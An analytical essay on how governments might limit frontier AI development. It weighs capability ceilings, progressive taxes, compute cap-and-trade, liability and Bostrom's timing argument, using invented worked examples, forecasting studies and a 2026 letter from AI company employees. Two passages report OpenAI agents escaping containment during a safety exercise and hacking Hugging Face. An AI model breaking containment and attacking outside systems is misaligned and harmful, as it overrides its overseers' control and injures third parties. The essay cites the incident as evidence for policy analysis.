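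The regulator could raise the tax rate as the level rises. Suppose development is free up to 0.73, where a tax begins at a rate of 1 per level, and the rate doubles with every further 0.1 of a level. A risk-neutral developer that is certain of safety and values each level at 1 stops at 0.73. One that values each level at 32 stops at 1.23, and one that values each at 1,000 stops at 1.73. So if the regulator underestimates the developer's gains by a factor of a thousand, the developer goes only one level too far. If the rate doubled every 0.01 of a level, it would go only a tenth of a level too far. But a steeper tax is also closer to a fixed ceiling, so a developer that is right about safety can gain less.

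### When the keenest company is the most dangerous

A tax schedule can take any shape, including that of a ceiling, so a regulator with enough information should never do worse with a flexible tax than with a simple limit. Kang studies which schedule is best when the regulator has poor information. The regulator in that model knows how much people want a product and how much harm or benefit a unit does to others on average, but not whose consumption does the most harm or benefit. It picks the schedule whose worst possible outcome is best.

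Suppose two companies each want one unit of computing power, worth 12 to the first and 8 to the second (the figures are again invented). The two units would do 20 of harm in total, an average of 10 each. With a tax of 10 per unit, only the first company buys. If its unit is the one that does all the harm, society loses 8. If the second company's unit would have done all the harm, society gains 12. Banning both purchases produces no gain or loss either way, so the ban has the better worst case. But if the regulator knows that the first company is no more harmful than the second, the first company's unit does at most 10 of harm, and the tax guarantees a gain of at least 2.

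Kang proves more generally that if a regulator doesn't know whether the keenest buyers of a harmful product do more or less damage than others, the best rule is a ceiling on how much each buyer may have. If it knows that the keenest buyers do the least damage, a uniform tax can be best. The paper develops this mainly for products with wider benefits, such as vaccines, where a uniform subsidy is best if the people keenest to be vaccinated are also the most likely to spread the disease.

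It is unclear whether that is true of AI companies. A company might be keen to buy computing power because it has found a safe and valuable use for it, or because it cares little about the risk. felipecalerof suspects that, for AI that speeds up AI research, the companies willing to pay the most could also be the most dangerous. If nobody knows how willingness to pay relates to danger, Kang's result favours the ceiling. But the result assumes that the harms of many buyers add up, whereas a single AI company might cause a catastrophe alone. It also uses the average harm, which nobody can yet estimate well for AI.

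Tradable permits have a similar problem. Under a cap-and-trade scheme, a government limits total pollution, issues allowances up to that limit, and lets companies trade them. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes such a system for the computing power used to run AI. The scheme is meant to cut emissions and let academics and small companies earn money from being efficient, not to prevent catastrophes.

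If the government capped total computing power and let companies trade allowances, it would still need a separate limit on each company or training run. With carbon dioxide, it doesn't matter who buys the allowance, because a ton does the same damage wherever it comes from. But as felipecalerof points out, a FLOP spent on frontier research is not interchangeable with one spent in a start-up. Trading could move computing power from thousands of harmless projects to one company with a very large model while the total stayed within the cap.

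How a government hands out allowances also matters. It can give each company a fraction of what it used in the past, so a company that used 10^27 FLOP might receive 9 × 10^26. Most existing carbon schemes instead use a benchmark, such as a permitted amount of carbon dioxide per ton of steel, and a company that makes more steel receives more allowances. This rewards efficiency but doesn't fix total emissions. For a government worried about AI capability, efficiency also has a drawback, since it weakens any limit set in FLOP. Bornstein and Bedi admire the Chinese company DeepSeek for matching frontier models with far less computing power after American export controls restricted its access to chips.

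### Gradual adoption and liability

Governments can also use prices to control how quickly people adopt a technology that already exists. In the model of Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), society learns about the dangers of a new technology over time, and the best course is to adopt it gradually. A tax on use could start high and fall if no serious harm appeared. Koh and Sanguanmoo note that learning in this model is public and proceeds at the same pace whatever anyone does, so society gives up some benefits by waiting but still learns about the dangers.

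Gans (2024) instead assumes that people learn only if someone adopts the technology. Waiting then yields no information, which strengthens the case for starting sooner. Gans also considers liability, under which the company pays after harm happens.

Unlike taxes and ceilings, liability gives a company a reason to use its private knowledge in society's interest. In the first example, where a safe model brings a gain of 10 and an unsafe one does 300 of harm, a company that had to pay for all of the harm would need to be 97% confident that the model was safe, just as the regulator would. It would stop if its test results were troubling and go on if they were excellent, without anyone having to ask what it believed.

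If the company goes bankrupt once it has paid 100, it will proceed at any confidence above 100/110, or 91%. At 95%, it expects to gain 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, while society expects to lose 5.5. Raising the damages a court can award makes no difference, because the company can't pay more than 100. If the harm were 3,000 instead of 300, society would want 99.7% confidence, but the company would still need only 91%. Liability therefore weakens as the possible damage grows, and it fails completely if no court survives the catastrophe.

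Bornstein and Bedi mention a partial remedy in which an AI company pays a deposit and gets it back with interest if its model has caused no safety problems after a set period. This ensures that the money is available, but the deposit can't be larger than the company can raise. Compulsory insurance could raise that limit to what insurers can pay. Insurers would also have a reason to inspect the company, but would have the same difficulty as a regulator in finding out what it knows.

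Liability also can't correct an honest mistake about safety. A company that believes its model is 99% safe when the evidence supports only 90% would proceed even if it had to pay for all the harm it caused. Full liability gives the company the right incentives, but the company still decides based on its own estimate of the risk.

### A tax below a cap

These weaknesses are a reason to combine the instruments. felipecalerof proposes an annual cap on the computing power that each company may use for research and development, with a progressive tax on amounts just below the cap. The tax threshold would be high enough to exempt small companies. A separate cap on any single training run would stop a company from using its whole allowance on one very large model. Companies could raise their research cap by getting a safety case approved, so safety work would help them grow.

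The annual cap limits the speed of development more than the level it can reach, because a company gets a new allowance every year. The cap applies to research because final training runs account for only about a tenth of the computing power used in research and development, although that figure comes from a single laboratory in a single year. felipecalerof prefers this to a flat tax on AI output, which would burden harmless uses and affect the development of stronger models only indirectly. To address job losses, the proposal adds a tax on use that rises with a system's capability.

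Koh and Sanguanmoo's theorem counts against any tax below the limit, but the worked example suggests that such a tax does little harm if it covers only the levels just below the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.73 and a tax of 0.1 per level applies between 0.5 and 0.73. A developer that learns nothing and has little to gain stops at 0.5 to avoid the tax, and the regulator's expected loss rises from 0.60 to 0.64.

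But suppose the original developer, with c = 0.5, has received bad news by level 0.5 and is down to 70% confidence. Without the tax, it continues to 0.73, and the regulator's expected loss at 70% confidence is 1.13. With the tax, it stops at 0.5, and the loss is 0.97. The tax stops some weakly optimistic developers that would continue under the ceiling alone. If the regulator has misjudged what the developer stands to gain, the tax may fail to stop it at 0.5, but the ceiling still stops it at 0.73.

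## The case against any development ceiling

Opponents of any ceiling argue that a compulsory stop would make matters worse, even if advanced AI is dangerous and its developers are too confident. They say it would restrain only those who obeyed it, hold back medicines and other benefits, stay in force after it was no longer needed, and give lasting power to anyone permitted to exceed it.

### What governments can control

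In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026), a former Under Secretary for Science at the US Department of Energy, argues that governments can regulate how people use AI but not how capable it becomes. Uses such as hiring, lending and medical diagnosis take place within a country and under its laws, and governments have already begun to regulate them. Development is worldwide, and Koonin thinks any limit on it would be hard to verify, costly for countries to keep and unpopular with the many people who want better AI.

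On verification, Koonin compares AI with other weapons technologies. Nuclear weapons need enrichment plants and reactors, which satellites and air samples can reveal. Biological weapons need less, but a company that makes DNA to order can check for dangerous sequences, and a state that vaccinates its own people before an attack may give itself away. From the outside, a data centre training an AI model looks like one forecasting the weather. The methods are public, and anyone can copy a finished model in seconds.

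This objection is much stronger against a low ceiling than a high one. A thousand advanced chips could exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in under twelve days, but a run of 10^27 FLOP would take 100,000 of them almost four months. Koonin's paper describes frontier development as the work of dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions, but also counts its concentration in a few private companies as a reason for concern. A ceiling near the frontier has to restrain only those companies, at least until others catch up or training becomes cheaper.

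One argument against a ceiling is that countries break agreements when compliance no longer suits their interests. Koonin cites the Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris climate agreements, and expects an AI agreement to be harder to sustain because AI also brings military power. Democracies would comply under public scrutiny, while authoritarian states would comply only if they chose to. Koonin calls a rule that slowed only the West "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution."

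A serious objection to a ceiling in one country is that its rivals might overtake it. The objection is weaker against a shared ceiling. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost and gets a small part of the benefit, whereas a country that doesn't build a model it believes could kill its own citizens protects them directly. The comparison with climate therefore fits governments that doubt the danger better than those that fear it. Koonin says that nuclear agreements slowed the spread of weapons without preventing it, but a ceiling meant to buy time would partly succeed if it slowed development.

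Koonin's last constraint is political. Most countries lost little by giving up nuclear weapons, but giving up better AI would deprive them of help with cancer diagnosis, new drugs and higher crop yields. Doctors, farmers and software developers would press any government that imposed a ceiling to lift it. But Koonin stresses that these benefits "are arriving now", so a ceiling at or above today's frontier would not take away the models that provide them. It would hold back only the further benefits of stronger models, whose future users have less reason to organize.

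Koonin wants governments to invest in defences, keep the United States at the frontier, fund research into how models work, and seek narrow treaties against uses such as designing biological weapons. But Koonin's own argument about verification also weakens the case for these treaties. Using a finished model takes far less hardware than training one, so inspectors who couldn't find the training would be unlikely to find a banned use.

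Rules about use also miss dangers that arise inside the developer. When OpenAI's agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, no customer was using them. Koonin partly covers this case by proposing that companies keep records of capabilities, tests and incidents for a government body, and that this body could require companies to reduce a risk. But Koonin rejects approval before release because it "implies the ability to stop something", and a regulator would need that ability if the company could not adequately reduce the risk.

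### What delay costs the living

A ceiling that worked would also harm people. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure most of what kills them.

Bostrom, a philosopher, begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, they would have about 1,400. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching gives the average person more years if

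(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. In the first worked example, the regulator needed to be 97% confident of safety because an unsafe model did 30 times as much harm as a safe one did good. Here the gain is 1,360 years and the loss 40, so the same rule asks for only 3%.

The result depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence added 20 years instead of 1,360, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%. It also depends on counting only people who are already alive. If future generations would otherwise live a total of 100,000 years for each person alive today (an invented figure), extinction would destroy those years too, and the highest acceptable risk would drop to 1.3%. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) likewise found that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and that people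 who care only about their own survival should accept more.

Most supporters of a ceiling want to launch later, not never, so Bostrom also calculates how long to wait. Let p be the present risk, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, m the yearly death rate before the launch and n the rate after it. The best delay in years is

(1/r) × ln[ p(m + r) / (m − n) ],

or zero if that is negative. Bostrom sets m at 1/40 and n at 1/1,400. If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is only eight months. A year's wait would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die in that year, and four in five of them would have survived an immediate launch. The two effects nearly cancel. With a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is about nine years.

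The death rate in this calculation is too high for a short delay. An average of 40 remaining years doesn't mean that one person in 40 dies this year, because most people are young and will die decades from now. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.8% of the world's population a year. At that rate, the formula gives an optimal wait of about eleven years instead of eight months. The true answer would be somewhat lower, since the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, but still years.

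Other assumptions matter less. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the eight months become about two and a half years. The best date is also earlier for people who are old, ill or poor, because they have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain than someone young and comfortable. A government that gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore wait less.

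Even if we accept Bostrom's numbers, they count against long delays rather than all ceilings. Bostrom would move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment, when researchers could test the system itself. A ceiling just below deployment, lifted after a year or two, would fit that advice, but one that held development well short of AGI for decades would not. Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, and a foreword to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. Häggström's *Full speed ahead* nevertheless reads the paper as a case for rushing and calls that position abhorrent.

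Bostrom's argument weakens the common defence that a government can lift a ceiling but nobody can undo a catastrophe. Lifting a ceiling would not bring back the people who died while it was in force. Defenders have to argue instead that extinction is the greater loss, because it would also kill everyone who could have survived the delay and prevent all later generations.

### Rules that stay too strict

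A regulator might also set the ceiling too low and never raise it. Opponents can point to American drug law. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in Europe, Congress required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and removed the time limit on the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) decisions.

*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) estimated the law's effect on the number of new drugs introduced each year. Peltzman modelled that number from the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs, using data from 1948 to 1962. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, but companies introduced only 16. The United States also fell behind Britain. Companies introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs in the United States as in Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52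 times as many in 1966–71.

Fewer new drugs would be no loss if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if drugs from before 1962 had been useless, doctors would have abandoned them after some experience and their sales would have fallen. But those drugs had 8.3% of their markets after one year and the same share after four. Peltzman used prices and sales to calculate that the law cost patients $300–400 million a year in lost benefits and another $50 million in higher prices. It saved them at most $100–150 million on useless drugs, and probably less than half that. The net effect was like a 5–10% tax on all prescriptions.

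Peltzman concluded that the figures would have looked much the same if Congress had imposed an arbitrary quota on new drugs. That comparison weakens the case for a ceiling, which isn't designed to distinguish good projects from bad.

The study's main weakness as evidence about AI is that it leaves out rare disasters. Peltzman wrote that the analysis was inadequate for unusually harmful or beneficial drugs, and treated them in a separate work. According to Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), Peltzman found no significant gain in safety so far there and suggested that society should accept more tragedies like thalidomide in return for faster progress. Seidman calls this second analysis highly speculative because nobody knew how many disasters the law had prevented.

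The FDA attacked the study at Senate hearings in 1973. It said the decline had begun before 1962, which was true, but Peltzman's model already accounted for the earlier fall. It also said the number of truly important new drugs had held steady. Peltzman replied that such judgments were subjective, and that an unpublished version of the FDA's list showed a significant shift.

William Wardell, a pharmacologist, then compared the drugs available in the two countries and concluded that American caution had done more harm than good. Seidman recounts that the FDA approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972 because a single sceptical official could block them. The agency began removing such bottlenecks, and in 1974 Wardell testified that it had improved markedly. So an overcautious regulator did correct itself, but it took years and outside pressure.

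Regulators lean towards refusal because the victims of a bad approval can testify before Congress, while people a missing drug would have saved don't know who they are. The FDA's commissioner said the agency could find no congressional hearing in its history about a failure to approve a drug. Officials can move faster when delay has visible victims. *Peltzman Revisited*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, found that accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

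The history of drug regulation fits poorly with Koonin's political argument. Patients are as broad a constituency as the users of AI, yet the requirement to prove that drugs are effective has lasted more than 60 years. Opponents can argue that voters would soon force a ceiling up, or that it would stay too low for decades, but these can't both be true of the same ceiling.

Thalidomide is better evidence for stopping without proof of harm. The Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation* (2024) quotes two drug researchers who think that even the tests required after 1962 would have missed the birth defects, because laboratories rarely used the right strain of rodent. If so, those tests would not have prevented the disaster that led to them. The United States largely escaped because an FDA officer, Frances Kelsey, judged the drug's testing inadequate and kept it off the market. Waxman, a congressman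 who wrote several drug laws, argues that acting against misleading claims after a product is on sale cannot protect consumers.

A ceiling could expire on a fixed date unless legislators renewed it, which would put the burden on those who wanted to keep it. Even then, Bostrom describes how delay could become permanent if the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, because each generation of them will renew the ceiling. If the ceiling ended suddenly after chips and methods had improved, companies might leap far past the old level at once, so a regulator would do better to raise the ceiling in steps.

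### Who may go past the ceiling

Governments would be tempted to exempt their own security agencies from a ceiling. Bostrom warns that this would push AI work from civilian companies into the military, where it would focus more on destructive uses, face less democratic oversight and carry a greater risk that somebody uses AI to seize power. The international laboratory that Miotti proposes, MAGIC, would answer to several governments instead of one, but it too would have a monopoly on development above the ceiling.

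A body exempt from the ceiling would extend its lead for as long as the ceiling lasted, because the law would stop anyone else from catching up. The exempt body would also produce most of the evidence on whether others could safely follow. Since it would lose its monopoly if the ceiling rose, it would have a reason to exaggerate the danger of letting them do so, whereas a company has a reason to exaggerate the safety of the next step.

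A ceiling without exemptions, like the one Sanders and Casar propose for superintelligence, avoids this problem, but it prevents anyone from learning by doing above the ceiling and leaves no competitor to put pressure on the rule. Bostrom thinks an international ban of this kind is the most likely to become permanent, and that the apparatus for enforcing it could lead towards a totalitarian system. He finds it more attractive for the leading company to use its lead to take extra precautions, since such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But it would last only a few months at present, and it leaves the decision to the developer, whose optimism was the reason for a ceiling.

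Regulation can also entrench established companies. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that drug innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies as American rules grew stricter and development costlier. This is a stronger objection to duties and approvals than to a simple ceiling, which requires nothing of companies until they reach it and stops the leaders first. The exception is a ceiling below existing models, as in the MIRI treaty draft. The draft would let people keep using today's models but forbid anyone to train equally capable ones, so newcomers could not match the current leaders' products.

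### What better drafting can fix

Two objections apply to every ceiling, even if legislators set it high enough, include a procedure for raising it and exempt no favoured laboratory. First, any ceiling that holds will postpone the benefits of whatever safe AI lies above it, though the loss is smaller if the ceiling is high or brief. Second, a ceiling needs an authority strong enough to enforce it, and that authority might abuse its power or fail to bind other countries.

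Koh and Sanguanmoo don't defend quantity limits in general either. They say their account of the worst case shows when "coarse" quantity rules such as quotas perform poorly, as well as when taxes do. Their theorem supports free development up to the level society would choose given the regulator's evidence. The MIRI draft would require approval for every run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Because this restricts development well below the draft's own ceiling, the theorem doesn't support the draft.

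The theorem also takes society's estimate of the stakes as an input. A regulator who accepted Bostrom's figures and was 90% confident that a launch would succeed would expect it to add 0.9 × 1,360 − 0.1 × 40 = 1,220 years to the average life. If the only alternative were never to launch, that regulator would prefer the highest level that technology allows, so the best ceiling would not stop any developer.

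## How optimistic developers are, and about what

A developer can be optimistic that its next system will be safe, and also that its research will succeed. It is often more optimistic about one than the other. For example, a company might be almost sure that it will build AI that does its own research within two years, but much less sure that people could control it. A ceiling has a different effect in each case, because as time passes without news, the developer becomes more confident in safety and less hopeful of a breakthrough.

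Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), in *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, capture both effects in one equation. Suppose a good project produces breakthroughs at a rate of g a year, a bad one produces breakdowns at a rate of d a year, and a single event of either sort settles the question. While nothing happens, the belief p that the project is good changes at a rate of

(d − g) × p × (1 − p).

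In bad-news learning, d is larger than g, and a developer that was willing to start continues until a failure occurs. In breakthrough learning, g is larger, and the developer eventually gives up unless it has a breakthrough.

### When the breakthrough does not come

Suppose a research project is either possible or hopeless, meaning it will never succeed. If it is possible, success comes at a constant rate of r a year, so the chance of no success after t years is e^(−rt). By Bayes' rule, t years without success multiply the odds that the project is possible by e^(−rt).

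As an invented example, suppose r is 0.5, so a project that can succeed has about a 39% chance of doing so in its first year. Success is worth 10 and ends the project, and the work costs 1 a year. At belief p, the work brings in an average of 0.5 × 10 × p = 5p a year, so it is worthwhile when p is above 0.2.

A developer that starts at 80% has odds of 4 to 1 and will stop when they fall to 1 to 4, which takes ln(16)/0.5, or 5.5 years. A regulator that starts at 30% would stop after 1.1 years. If the regulator imposes its own deadline, the project loses the chance of succeeding between 1.1 and 5.5 years. The developer puts that chance at 42% and the regulator at 16%. After subtracting the cost of the work, the developer thinks the deadline loses 2.4 units, and the regulator thinks it saves 1.9.

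When a developer has misplaced hope of a breakthrough, a stopping level saves money. If that money is the developer's own, the regulator has little reason to interfere, because the mistake harms only the developer and its investors and ends by itself after five and a half years. In bad-news learning, by contrast, a developer that sees no warning has no reason to stop, and the harm falls mostly on other people. A stopping level against misplaced hope therefore makes sense mainly when somebody else is paying or when success would be dangerous.

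### Restraining the optimists

Guo (2016), in *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation*, works out what a research funder should do about the first of these problems. The researcher knows more than the funder about how promising the project is. The researcher also values success more, so wants to continue for longer even when they agree on how promising it is. The funder can't pay the researcher to be honest and can only limit what the researcher does.

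Guo's best rule leaves pessimistic researchers completely free and restrains optimistic ones. To see why, suppose the researcher in the example still values success at 10 but the funder values it at 5, so the funder wants to stop once belief falls to 40%. The researcher's starting belief is 30%, 50% or 80%, and the funder thinks these equally likely. The best single deadline is then about two years.

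| Researcher's starting belief | Would stop if free | Funder would prefer | Stops under the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.1 years | Not to start | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 2.8 years | 0.8 years | 2.0 years |
| 80% | 5.5 years | 3.6 years | 2.0 years |

The deadline doesn't affect the pessimist, who gives up before it but still works longer than the funder would like. The most optimistic researcher has to stop too soon. Guo finds more generally that pessimists experiment too much and the most optimistic researchers too little. The funder would like to give the 80% researcher more time, but the 50% researcher would then claim to be at 80%.

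Guo proves that no more complicated rule does better, given a condition on how researchers' beliefs are distributed. The funder also has no reason to abandon the rule later, because on average it wants the researchers who reach the deadline to stop, even though some of them are justified in their optimism.

This looks much like Koh and Sanguanmoo's rule, with freedom up to a limit and a hard stop beyond it. But Guo's funder knows how the researcher learns and how often researchers hold each belief, while Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator knows neither. Guo's researcher also has private information only at the start, because everyone sees the successes. In *Delegating learning*, Escobar and Zhang (2021) study a researcher who starts with the same information as the funder and then learns in private, which is closer to an AI company's position.

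The rules also differ in how they treat success. Guo's deadline moves back after each encouraging result, which gives the researcher more time. That is sensible when the only question is whether the project works. For AI it could be the wrong approach, because a breakthrough shows that the company can build a more powerful system but gives little evidence about whether the system is safe. A regulator that extended the limit after every advance in capability would give companies the most freedom just after the stakes had risen.

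### When a developer is optimistic about both

Now suppose the project would produce a powerful AI system. As in the earlier example, the system is worth 10 if it is safe and does 300 of harm if it isn't, and the company bears 30 of that harm. The company starts out 80% sure that it can build the system and 90% sure that the system would be safe. If the system is possible, success still comes at a rate of 0.5 a year. If the system would be unsafe, its prototypes give a clear warning at the same rate, and the company then stops.

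If the company's confidence in safety stayed at 90%, it would value success at 6 on average and give up after 4.2 years. But each year without a warning raises that confidence, and with it the value of success, so the company continues for 5.5 years. By then it sees only a 21% chance that the system is possible, but a 99% chance that it would be safe.

A regulator with the same beliefs would never want the project to run. At first the system is too likely to be unsafe, and by the time it looks safe enough, the chance of success no longer justifies the cost. Over the whole project, the company's expected gain is 3.1 and society's expected loss is 7.7.

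About 87% of the expected harm comes from systems that the company finishes in the first two years, when an unsafe prototype has had little time to show warning signs. If the company had initially been only 30% sure that the system was possible, it would not have started, so doubt about capability would have protected society as effectively as a ceiling would.

Those doubts offer little protection while AI research keeps succeeding. Each success restores hope, so developers never go through the long disappointment that would end a failing project. If progress stalled for several years, companies might cut their spending on their own. A ceiling would then matter less, and less would be lost by having one. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that its proposed age limit on the models used for AI research has the most effect if progress is fast, so people who doubt that it will be fast have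 less reason to object.

Companies can also reassure one another. In one of the models that Hörner and Skrzypacz survey, each player sees whether the other has quit but not what the other has found. A rival that keeps going is then a good sign, because it would have quit if its results had been bad enough. An AI company may likewise be reassured that its rivals are still building. This inference is sound if the rivals would stop on seeing danger, but not if they would keep building anyway for fear of losing the race.

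### How dangerous experts think AI is

The hundredfold disagreement about extreme risks comes from a forecasting tournament described in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023). The tournament brought together specialists in various risks and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions about world events. The median AI specialist estimated a 12% chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a few years. The median superforecaster estimated about 2%. Participants debated each other for months, with prizes for persuasive arguments, but the gap hardly narrowed.

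In the first worked example, the regulator would allow the next model if the risk was below about 3%. It would therefore let the company proceed if it believed the superforecasters, but not if it believed the specialists. Nate Soares of MIRI describes an even larger disagreement in a comment quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He says some experts put the chance of destroying civilization at 2–20% and others put it above 90%, and that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about it this way.

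More evidence of the kind we have now may not settle disagreements about AI timing and risk. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about both.

Developers may not be the optimists in this dispute. Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe is far above the superforecasters' median. With the invented stakes of the first example, his estimate would be weak optimism, low enough for the company to proceed but too high for the regulator to agree. The comparison is loose because his estimate covers all AI development, not one training run. Amodei may also think that rivals would create much of the risk even if Anthropic stopped. If so, Anthropic's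 decision to continue is weak evidence of how much risk it would accept if it were the only developer.

### The record on capability

Forecasts of AI capabilities have a longer record, with large errors in both directions. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work people can do.

Recent forecasts have often been too low. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts of AI's score on a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected the best score in mid-2022 to be about 13%, but it was 50% (Steinhardt, *AI Forecasting: One Year In*, 2022). In Karger's tournament, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI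 reached that standard in July 2025.

Forecasts of more general abilities have moved in the same direction. Sarma and colleagues report that the median expert in one large survey expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years sooner than in a survey a year before. The median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Prediction markets and models based on computing power also show a shift towards earlier dates, which makes it more credible. But the wording of a question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years, and too few of these forecasts have reached their dates for anyone to check how well calibrated the methods are.

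Researchers inside the companies have been surprised too. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, wrote of being surprised every few months by the speed of progress, "no matter how often I update my predictions". The comment appears in *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the employees' statements.

Developers who expected rapid progress have recently been closer to the truth than people who doubted it. This is a reason to place some trust in their forecasts about capability, but much less in their forecasts about safety, which are harder to test against experience. Suppose one forecaster gives each of ten capability results an 80% chance, another gives each a 50% chance, and all ten happen. If the results are independent, this outcome is about 110 times as likely under the first forecast as under the second. Suppose instead that one forecaster puts the risk of a catastrophe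 at 1% a year and another puts it at 10%. Ten years without a catastrophe are only 2.6 times as likely under the first forecast as under the second, and if a catastrophe did happen, there might be nobody left to correct the forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, checked the short-term questions in 2025 and found no clear link between how accurate participants had been and how worried they were about human extinction. Their accuracy on those questions therefore did not show who was right about extinction risk.

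A developer that underestimates progress may have less reason to be confident about safety. Koh and Sanguanmoo quote Amodei as saying that Anthropic monitors its models in "a continuous process where we don't get taken by surprise." A company whose models are repeatedly more capable than its researchers expected will find it hard to rule out surprises. A safety plan that assumes two years of preparation could fail if the new abilities arrive in one.

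### Near misses and confident founders

Koh and Sanguanmoo's developer reasons correctly from what it sees, but real people often draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but by luck did not. Dillon and Tinsley found in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008) that people judged a manager whose project had escaped failure by luck much as they judged one whose project had simply succeeded. People who knew about earlier near misses also made riskier choices.

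People's reaction to a near miss depends on how they see it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin presented people with hazards such as hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling. Participants who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took fewer precautions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more.

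The difference could decide whether a company continues. Suppose a company is 90% confident that its technology is safe, and that a certain kind of near miss is twice as likely if the technology is harmful. After two such near misses, its confidence should fall to 69%, and the company in the first example should stop. If it instead counts each near miss as a success and doubles the odds of safety, its confidence rises to 97%, and it appears to meet even the regulator's standard.

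OpenAI's response to its agents' breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 looks more like the cautious reaction. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called the breach the first one experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. He later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt. But the breach had visible victims. If engineers quietly caught a fault before it did any damage, developers could more easily record it as proof that the safeguards worked.

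Company founders are also more confident than their prospects justify. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg surveyed nearly 3,000 new business owners for *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (1988). They found that 81% gave their own business at least a 70% chance of success, and a third said success was certain. The owners were less hopeful about similar businesses. For *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit* (2007), Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza followed inventors whom expert evaluators had advised to give up. About half kept putting time into their inventions.

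These studies concern commercial success, so they bear on whether developers overrate their chances of a breakthrough or a profit. They are weak evidence about safety, because an overoptimistic restaurant owner, for example, mostly risks their own savings, and restaurant owners don't talk about bankruptcy the way AI founders talk about catastrophe.

Selection can produce overconfidence even if nobody is biased. Suppose ten equally skilled teams each estimate the probability that a technology is safe, and the evidence supports 90%. Their errors in log odds are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The most confident team will typically estimate about 98%. If one team is enough to build the technology, the team that goes ahead will tend to be the one that most overestimated its safety. Unlike careful reasoning within each team, a ceiling that binds all ten prevents this.

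### What the employees said

The strongest evidence of what developers believe is "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that AI company employees published on 28 July 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives had signed it, and a few days later Willison (2026) put the total number of signatories at 1,324. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and both companies endorsed the letter.

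The letter expresses high expectations for AI capabilities but doubt about safety. It says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk of capabilities advancing faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter calls for the means to slow down if necessary, not a pause.

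The letter's signatories disagreed about how dangerous AI development is. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the pace was dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were most likely, but that the risk of catastrophic ones was high enough to take seriously. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, also of Anthropic, called building systems smarter than people without knowing how to control them "insane and suicidal". All three could sign because the letter asked only for the option to slow down.

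The signatories are also a selective sample. According to a count that thezvi reproduces, they made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, worried about their jobs or never read the text. Senior researchers signed at a higher rate, and they probably know more about the next models than the average employee does.

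A developer's admission of danger doesn't commit it to act, but it is still some evidence. A developer seeking permission to continue has a reason to exaggerate safety, so an admission of danger is more credible than a reassurance. Such admissions can also serve companies' interests, because they advertise how powerful the products are and could lead to common rules that restrain rivals.

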